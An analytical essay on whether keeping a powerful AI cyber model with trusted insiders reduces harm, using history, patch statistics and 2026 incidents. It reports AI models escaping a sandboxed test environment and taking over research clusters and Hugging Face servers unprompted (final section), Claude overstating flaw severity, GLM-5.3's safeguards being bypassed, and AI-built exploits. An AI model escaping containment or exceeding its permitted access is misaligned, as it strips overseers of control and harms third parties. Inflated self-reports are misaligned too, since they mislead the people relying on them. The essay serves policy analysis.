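The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence institute, had sent the letters alone. Genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask of spores, RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. Investigators ruled out the other people with access to it, and found that Ivins had worked unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. They suggested he acted because his life's work seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. Ivins killed himself in July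 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the case against him. The FBI had earlier suspected another former employee of the institute, Steven Hatfill, and later cleared him.

The FBI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because some of the same mutations could have arisen separately. The spores also had not come straight from the flask, so somebody must have grown a new batch. The council did not examine the police evidence and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

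If the FBI was right, a man whom the government trusted to defend the country against anthrax carried out an attack that a rich cult could not. This would support both Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that skill is the main barrier and the worry that a restriction leaves the capability with the very people able to use it. The case is weaker evidence for the first point than for the second, because the council could not determine how much skill the attacker needed and estimated that preparing the spores could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. On the second point, no other suspect has emerged who fits the evidence better, but one man who never stood trial is a poor basis for estimating how often insiders misuse their access.

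### Cryptography

Cryptography is the clearest case of a capability that governments failed to contain. For centuries, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that the recipient might instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one private for unlocking them. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this, which relied on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997.

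GCHQ's secrecy did not stop other people from having the same idea. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle of public-key cryptography in 1976, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Clifford Cocks at GCHQ. GCHQ had been ahead by six years on the idea and by less than four on the method. Computer networks had made the problem interesting, and the academics solved it with mathematics alone, without spies or leaked documents.

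American officials predicted that strong encryption would let foreign governments, terrorists and criminals hide from surveillance, and tried to restrict it in two ways. The first was export control. The law classed strong encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s companies could freely export most encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours by trying possibilities on about 250 machines.

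Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books, and anyone overseas could scan the pages. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold strong encryption that American companies could not export. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

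The second restriction was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993. It would have given everyone strong encryption, but the government would have held a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, for use with legal authorisation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the part of the system that let police identify the key. Few people bought a device whose key the government held when they could get encryption without that condition, and the project ended within a few years.

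The officials were right that encryption would spread and that criminals would use it, but they gave too little weight to what everyone else would gain. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Online shopping and banking depend on it. The export rules also did harm that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that an attacker could break one for about $100 of rented computing.

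Advocates of open AI models often cite this history, and it shows that restrictions work poorly on something people can write down and copy. It is less useful for predicting harm, because encryption mainly protects its users, so spreading it helped defenders directly. A model that writes exploits helps whoever runs it, and defenders benefit only if they find and repair the flaws first.

### "Nobody but us"

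The US National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has to decide what to do when it finds a flaw in software that both sides use. If it tells the maintainer, everyone becomes safer, but the agency loses a way in. Its officials developed a test called "nobody but us", or NOBUS. If they believed that no other country could find or exploit the flaw, they could keep it secret, on the reasoning that this exposed Americans to little risk. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit.

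Under NOBUS, the NSA kept flaws because it expected that others would not get them, whereas Anthropic gave insiders Mythos Preview because it expected others to get the same capability soon. In both cases trusted insiders hold the capability, but Glasswing participants are supposed to get flaws repaired, while the NSA left them open.

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. The agency realised that the group might also have EternalBlue and warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used it to spread by itself to computers in some 150 countries, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom.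 It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The patch had been available for 59 days. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported Windows, although the health service's computing agency had sent warnings. In June another attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit among other methods and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

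The NSA lost its tool through a leak, so no rival had to discover this flaw independently. The "nobody but us" test did not cover leaks, because officials were asking how hard the flaw was to find. Using an exploit can also reveal it to others. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which other researchers link to China, had used versions of NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published their copies. Symantec thought the group might have observed an NSA attack and copied the tools from it.

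Two studies from 2017 disagree about how often people independently discover the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined just over 200 secret exploits that a private group had collected since 2002. It estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and a widely used encryption library. It found that 15% to 20% of them were discovered independently by two or more people within a year.

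The difference between these rates matters a great deal to an agency that holds many software flaws. Suppose it holds ten, and others find each one independently of the rest. If each flaw has a 5.7% chance of being found in a year, the chance that somebody else finds at least one in that time is 1 − 0.943¹⁰, or 44%. At 15% per flaw it is 80%, and at 20% it is 89%.

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from professionals who chose flaws that would stay hidden, and RAND could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so it would have missed a Russian agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues used records of flaws that people had reported to the maintainers, often for a reward. Many people search for such flaws at once, so two of them are more likely to find the same one. RAND's figure is probably too low for popular software,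 and Herr's is probably too high for obscure flaws in programs that few people examine.

Both studies describe human searchers. Two people who run the same AI model on the same code will presumably find more of the same flaws than two people with different training and habits. If so, the rates from 2017 underestimate how quickly someone else will now find a secret flaw. That would weaken "nobody but us" as a reason to hoard flaws and strengthen the case for repairing them early.

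### Technologies that states chose not to build

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects cases in which governments or companies delayed or abandoned a technology that looked valuable, often while contemporaries thought it inevitable. People who discuss inevitability tend to remember the weapons that spread instead. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's planned bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States have started or seriously considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas has since listed about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need further study.

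Some of these are doubtful examples of restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a cultural preference for petrol engines, but poor batteries must have contributed a lot. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. We can learn little about whether states would give up a technology that works by looking at ones that failed on cost.

Maas replies that a weapon nobody built leaves few traces, and people who come across it later tend to assume it could never have worked. They then conclude that states always build what they can. In some of his cases, states held back because of risk, treaties or public pressure. In others, the work ended because of rivalry between ministries or a change of government rather than good judgment, but these cases still show that a technology can be stopped for reasons other than technical limits.

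He does not think AI is a promising candidate for abandonment. States have found it easier to abandon technologies that took many years to produce anything useful, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. He considers these features weak or absent in AI. An unfinished atomic bomb earns nothing, whereas every stage of AI development so far has produced something companies can sell.

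### Which features AI models share

The four histories differ in what a newcomer has to obtain. AI needs two rows in the comparison because training a leading model is very different from running a published one.

| Capability | Scarce material | Hands-on skill | Ease of copying | Restraint by treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | A whole industry's worth | Designs copy easily, the material doesn't | Strong, with inspections |
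| Biological weapons | Little, since many agents occur in nature | High at every stage | Microbes multiply, skill doesn't | A ban without inspections, which the Soviet Union broke |
| Cryptography | None | Low once it is in software | Complete | Export controls only, which failed |
| Software exploits | None | High to write, low to reuse | Complete | Almost none |
| Training a leading AI model | Advanced chips in large numbers | High | Methods travel with staff | None |
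| Running a published AI model | Chips that anyone can rent | Low | Complete | None |

Training AI resembles the nuclear case in that a government can count and restrict the chips. But unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, which can't fall by much, the computation needed for a given level of AI performance falls every year, so a shortage of chips only delays the spread of that capability.

Once somebody publishes a model's weights, the same capability spreads as cryptography did. Nuclear weapons never spread this way, because publishing a design does not give anyone plutonium. Each new nuclear state has to decide for itself to build them, whereas a single AI developer can make a capability available to everyone.

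As a rough calculation, suppose *n* parties are able to act and each independently holds back with probability *p*. If each has to build its own weapon, the expected number of new holders is *n*(1 − *p*). If one publication is enough to spread the capability, the probability of containment is *pⁿ*. With 20 parties that each have a 70% chance of holding back, the first formula gives six new nuclear states, which is close to what happened after 1963, and the second gives a chance of containment below 0.1%. With five parties, that chance rises to 17%, or to 59% if each has a 90% chance of holding back.

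These parties don't decide independently. A government can forbid all the developers in its territory to publish, and one release can convince the next developer that holding back is pointless. But the calculation explains why the failure of Kennedy's forecast is only limited reassurance about AI. Although most states declined to build the bomb, a dangerous AI model could spread even if most developers declined to publish one.

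What people can do with a published model also depends on the field. In software, the model can carry out most of an attack itself, so anyone who downloads it gains much of the skill needed. Someone who wants to grow anthrax still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, even with an excellent biological model, and a government can keep controlling all three to slow that person down after the weights are public.

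## Whether the head start is used

The head start reduces harm only if defenders repair the flaws they find before attackers have a similar model. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter that called this interval the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The letter predicted more frequent and more complicated AI attacks in the coming months.

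The head start in writing exploits was already ending. That same month Z.ai released GLM‑5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete exploits on its own. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), said that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM‑5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. The newest closed models are better, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But the first insiders had a little under five months before anyone could download a model with the skill that had worried Anthropic most in April.

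### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

After a researcher or a model finds a flaw, a person reproduces it to check that it is real and how serious it is. The finder reports it privately to the maintainers, who write a fix, test it and release it in a new version. Everyone who runs the software then has to install that version. By convention, finders keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix comes out if the maintainers are quicker, so that users have time to update.

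Finding flaws used to be the slow part of securing software. In May Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had made finding them so much easier that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and fix them. Several maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, told the company that they were badly short of time. Some asked it to send its reports more slowly.

### Project Glasswing's results

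Anthropic had promised to report publicly on Glasswing within 90 days, and it published an initial update after 45. By then its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

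Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws had been independently confirmed or fixed. It explained that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk, which is true, but publishing totals would hardly do so. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote one of the 2017 studies of how often people rediscover flaws, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it.

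The numbers are better for a parallel effort, in which Anthropic itself scanned open-source software. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

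Anthropic (2026) published newer counts on its disclosure dashboard on 2 November. They cover flaws of every severity that its models had found in open-source software over the previous year.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by a Claude model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
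| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and most of those they confirmed had not yet gone to maintainers by that route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them all. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the 5,087 flaws that reached them. That percentage will probably rise, because many of the reports were recent. A flaw counts as fixed once maintainers release a new version, so the figure leaves out the further delay before users install it.

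Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, thinks the results are worse than the dashboard suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed on the day the dashboard listed 629. The ledger is probably incomplete, since Garrity had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. But his complaint that the company's counts don't match is fair, and even 629 is small compared with the number of flaws waiting.

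Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Claude exaggerates how serious its findings are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. If Glasswing's partners relied on the model's ratings, their 10,000 serious flaws might be closer to 6,000 by the maintainers' standards, which is still a lot.

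A long queue also wastes the work of finding flaws. By September, maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity blames the delay, because other people find the same flaws in the meantime. Some of the duplicates may instead be flaws that the scan listed twice.

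Attackers had used only 2 of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the count would be low whether attackers had no use for the flaws or maintainers fixed them in time, as the head start was meant to allow.

Repairs go much faster when an organisation owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the faster pace to customers fixing their own code, while open-source repairs go through volunteers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company has also fixed that many issues in its own systems. So much repair work needs paid staff more than it needs a restricted model. Most of the money Anthropic committed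 to Project Glasswing was credit for using Mythos Preview. The credit can also pay for the model to write patches, but somebody still has to review them.

In June Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting and fixing them, and many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. In October it launched a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request but leaves more of the checking to those maintainers. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports and confirmed 6, all of low severity, with 9 still to assess. Anthropic also plans, from January 2027, to cut the period of secrecy for serious flaws to 30 days. This may hurry maintainers who have been slow, but if maintainers are simply overloaded, attackers will learn the details before a fix exists.

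### Attackers can read the fixes

Publishing a fix for a software flaw can temporarily increase the danger to people who haven't installed it. The fix shows which lines of code were wrong, and an attacker can work backwards from them to an exploit. This used to take an expert a lot of time.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM‑5.3 could write such exploits for Firefox. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a fix in its code before Mozilla ships it to users. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day of release. It produced a working exploit in all six cases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user could lose files from their computer just by opening the attacker's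 web page.

The attacks were harder than the price suggests. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in all, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that was not yet public, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. But most software is updated more slowly than Firefox, which updates itself and now gets a new version every week. If a model can write an exploit within two days of a fix, software that people update once a year is exposed for nearly all of that year.

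Maintainers can reduce the risk by keeping a fix private until they are ready to ship it, though this is awkward for open-source projects that work in public. Ament and colleagues also recommend shortening the time between writing a fix and delivering it. Glasswing's partners can do this for their own products, but they can't make a hospital install an update.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 security researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to build working exploits and reported them to the foundation that maintains PHP. The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without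 logging in.

News of the PHP2Shell vulnerability leaked before the fix was ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack attempts began on 17 October and the fix came out on the 21st. Large numbers of attempts followed shortly afterwards. The security company OffSeq received the first suspicious request on its decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026).

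InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many site owners then spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. The new releases covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, but the flaws went back to version 5.4. Owners running older versions had to upgrade first or, for a few of those versions, apply the fix to the source code.

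A week after the fix, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. But the mass hacking many had feared did not happen in October, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. The answer depends on how many servers attackers would have taken over if the servers' owners had not hurried to protect them, which is very hard to estimate afterwards.

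The maintainers had known about the underlying bugs for two years, far longer than the head start Glasswing gave its partners. They didn't use the time because the bugs seemed harmless, but they became dangerous when AI made exploits easier to write. Many other projects presumably have a list of bugs that somebody once judged impossible to exploit. Defenders with early access to a strong model can go back through such lists, which is a better use of that access than adding new bugs to a queue that maintainers already can't clear.

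### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before the PHP episode, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models and writes Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had got out in April. GLM‑5.3 had by then been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. He expected an open-weight Mythos to cause more attacks, but by accelerating existing trends rather than suddenly changing the risk.

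On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this, "but I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, but he still thought people would muddle through. He pointed out that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. For example, someone who can attack Firefox through a web page must also get victims to visit that page.

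Lambert's evidence about April is indirect. GLM‑5.3 came out after insiders had been repairing software for months, whereas a leaked Mythos Preview could have been used against a version of Firefox with hundreds more flaws. But even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed only 421 of Anthropic's open-source findings by early September. Most of that software was therefore about as exposed to GLM‑5.3 as it would have been to Mythos Preview, and no disaster followed. This supports Lambert, though criminals may need more than a month or two to adopt a new tool, and undetected spying does not appear in the statistics.

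### How much a longer head start would help

The following model is only an illustration, with invented inputs. Let *c* be the share of important software that the insiders cover, *W* the head start in months, and *h* the time in which they fix half of the flaws in that software. If the flaws are spread evenly over all important software, then

*share of flaws fixed before spread = c × (1 − 2^(−W/h))*

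If insiders cover 60% of the software, have five months and fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, they fix 0.6 × (1 − 2^(−5/3)), or 41%, of all the flaws in time. The other rows change one or two of these inputs.

| Case | *c* | *W* | *h* | Share fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 41% |
| Head start twice as long | 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 54% |
| Repairs twice as fast | 0.6 | 5 | 1.5 | 54% |
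| Wider access | 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 62% |
| Wider access, repairs half as fast | 0.9 | 5 | 6 | 39% |

Wider access can therefore matter more than longer secrecy. However long the head start lasts, insiders who cover 60% of the software can't fix more than 60% of the flaws. Giving access to more organisations raises the risk of a leak, which would shorten *W*. But with 90% coverage, a head start of 2.6 months would do as much good as five months with 60%.

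However, the last row of the table shows that if the newcomers only find flaws and send them to the same tired maintainers, repairs slow down and the benefit disappears. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and health care, and said that hundreds of thousands would eventually need such tools. Organisations that repair their own systems raise *c* without making *h* much worse, but this may not be true of those that depend on volunteers for repairs.

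Three months is also an optimistic value of *h* for open-source software. Anthropic wrote in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but they had patched only 75 of 530 by then, and the average leaves out the slower repairs that were still unfinished. If the typical report was two months old in November, when maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws, *h* would be about ten and a half months. With *c* at 0.6 and *W* at five months, insiders would then fix only 17% of the flaws in time.

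The comparison between wider access and longer secrecy also changes at that speed. Doubling *W* multiplies the result by 1 + 2^(−W/h), while raising *c* from 0.6 to 0.9 always multiplies it by 1.5. Wider access is therefore better when the head start is longer than *h*, and doubling the head start is better when it is shorter than *h*. When *h* is ten and a half months, doubling the head start brings the result to 29% and widening access brings it to 25%. Getting *h* back down to three months would bring it to 41%. An advocate of restriction is therefore right that more time would help open-source software, but would do better to pay for more maintainers.

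The model also assumes that a fix works as soon as it exists. If users take two months to install it, insiders in the starting case effectively have three months instead of five, and the share falls from 41% to 30%.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named the idea behind *W* the "adaptation buffer" in her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. The buffer is the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading model and its becoming widely available. Toner thinks that trying to stop the spread permanently would require very intrusive controls, because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. She wants governments and companies to treat the buffer as limited time and use it to make society more resilient.

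This agrees with the argument for trusted insiders that dangerous capability will spread, but it supports privileged access less directly. The buffer exists because followers need time and money to catch up. Restricting the leading model may lengthen the buffer, but even people who never get access to the model can use that time to prepare if somebody tells them what is coming.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, gives a fuller account of what preparing could involve. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use by making it harder or less tempting, defend against it so that the attempt does no damage, or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, a software patch can defend a hospital against ransomware, and a hospital that never installs the patch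 can still limit the damage if it has backed up its records and practised restoring them.

Organisations can take such measures without waiting for a maintainer. Anthropic's May update recommends several, including secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs, because they help even when a patch arrives late. None of them requires access to Mythos Preview. The share of flaws fixed in time therefore understates what a head start can achieve, but much of the additional benefit comes from the warning rather than from access to the model.

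### Biology

In biology, defenders can't scan for weaknesses and patch them in advance, because people can't remove the features of the human body that a virus uses. Defenders also don't know which biological agent an attacker will choose, and a vaccine against one may do nothing against another.

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Eleven months was extraordinarily quick for a vaccine, but most of that time went on trials and manufacturing, which a better AI model would have done little to shorten. Similarly, a better tool for finding software flaws does little for a maintainer who already has a thousand unread reports.

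A head start of a few months could help more with measures that work against many biological agents. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile masks, filter the air in public buildings and test sewage for unfamiliar microbes. Early access to a biological AI model would mainly help the screening companies, because they could check whether it can disguise a dangerous sequence well enough to get past their filters. The other measures depend on budgets and laws, and a health ministry can start on them without access to the model once it has a credible warning.

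Excluding the public from a dangerous biological model can still be sensible. But because there is so little to repair during the head start, the benefit comes from keeping the capability away from attackers for longer. This argument for prevention gets weaker the more firmly one believes that the capability will soon spread anyway.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in recent months, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public.

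Anthropic had been more open in July, when Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use.

The December weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the algorithms rather than fix a few lines of code. Replacements already exist in the US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. These rely on different mathematics and, according to the two companies, don't share the weaknesses. Cryptographers were already moving to them when the July attacks came out. One of them, Matthew Green, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that, unless AI breaks the new methods too,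 there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (codebreaking).

Defenders need only a warning to make this repair. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old kind, so the companies can keep their methods secret with little harm to the bank. The US National Security Agency gave such a warning on 2 December, when it told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up the change immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expect the attacks to improve. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that it concerned anything that uses RSA (the 1977 method based on multiplying primes) or elliptic curves (a newer alternative). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*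 (Tsai, 2026) quotes both warnings.

Secrecy makes the companies' assurances harder to check. Independent cryptographers can't test whether a variant of the attack works against the new standards unless they know what the attack is. A warning also helps attackers a little, because they now know there is something to find.

The two companies don't expect to be alone for long. They point out that there are laboratories outside the US. They also found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory with a similar model could find them too. Both have brought forward the change in their own systems, which was several years away, to the first half of 2027. Most organisations are slower. A US government plan from 2022 gave federal agencies until 2035 to deal with most of the risk from quantum computers, and many small devices have encryption that their owners can't update.

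Changing algorithms does not protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can. Under a rule that the cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed for quantum computers, messages sent just before the change are at risk whenever *s + m* is greater than *z*, where *s* is how many years the messages must stay secret, *m* is how many years the sender takes to change algorithms, and *z* is how many years attackers need to find the method for breaking the old one. If the change takes six months and attackers need a year, a password that its owner replaces every three months is safe, but a medical record that should stay private for thirty years is not. Once an adversary has copied that record, a head start only delays when the adversary can read it.

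## Whether insiders can keep the capability and be trusted with it

The argument for trusted insiders assumes that they can keep the capability to themselves until it spreads and won't abuse it in the meantime. This assumption can fail in four ways: outsiders can steal the capability, authorised people can leak or misuse it, the model can do harm that nobody intended, and the holder can use it for its own advantage. Theft and leaks shorten the insiders' head start. Accidents and self-interested use do harm even while only insiders have the capability, so better security against theft and leaks doesn't prevent them.

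### Theft from outside

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's now-defunct DOGE office, told Anthropic that its AI agents had broken into the company's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (Crónica Viva, 2026), which draws on The Washington Post, says they reached data including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen a limited amount of information from its IT, sales and personnel systems, but said the intrusion did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude.

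Cathedral benefits if the findings seem alarming, which Anthropic would rather avoid. Anthropic said its monitoring had caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. If Anthropic is right about the weights, it keeps them well apart from its payroll, as defenders of restriction would hope. But Cathedral got in in less than a day, and a foreign intelligence service could spend months looking for a way from the business systems into the research systems. Internal messages would help the service, for example by showing which employees have access to what.

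A thief could also do a great deal of damage without the model's weights. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it published only cryptographic hashes of many unfixed flaws, which let it prove later what it had found without revealing the details now. It keeps those details on file until a fix is out, and most of the flaws its models have flagged are still unfixed. Many of these are presumably minor or false alarms, but anyone who stole the file would still have much of what they wanted Mythos Preview for, without having to search for the flaws themselves. Slow repairs therefore make theft more harmful, as well as wasting the head start.

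### Leaks and misuse by authorised people

People whom Anthropic had not vetted reportedly used Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group that communicated through a private Discord channel and worked out where the model was hosted. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously since the launch, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. It did not confirm the other details, which depend on Bloomberg's reporting.

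If the report is accurate, vetting the 50 or so Glasswing organisations could not have kept the group out, because it got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. The group also kept its access for more than two weeks. The harm appears to have been small, partly because these users happened to be curious rather than malicious. But they could only use the model and had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still end their access once it found out.

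In the second case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in a conference room used by executives. Officials described this as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises a Justice Department release, reports that staff found the device about two days after it was installed. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 but had no authority to enter the room. He has pleaded not guilty, as RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026) reported in November. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's report on the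 arrest.

Even if the charge is true, a recording of executives talking wouldn't give anyone a working model. It might reveal how the company trains its models or what it plans to build next, which would be very useful to a rival with its own chips.

Misuse is harder to detect than a leak, because someone who misuses a model may appear to be doing his job. A security tester with permission to write exploits could keep one and sell it. Vetting helps against people who already have a bad record, but less against those who change after they are hired. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, one of the country's trusted experts sent them.

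### Accidents caused by the model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to be isolated. The models escaped and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test data to a public page. The models later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No human had told them to do any of these things. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

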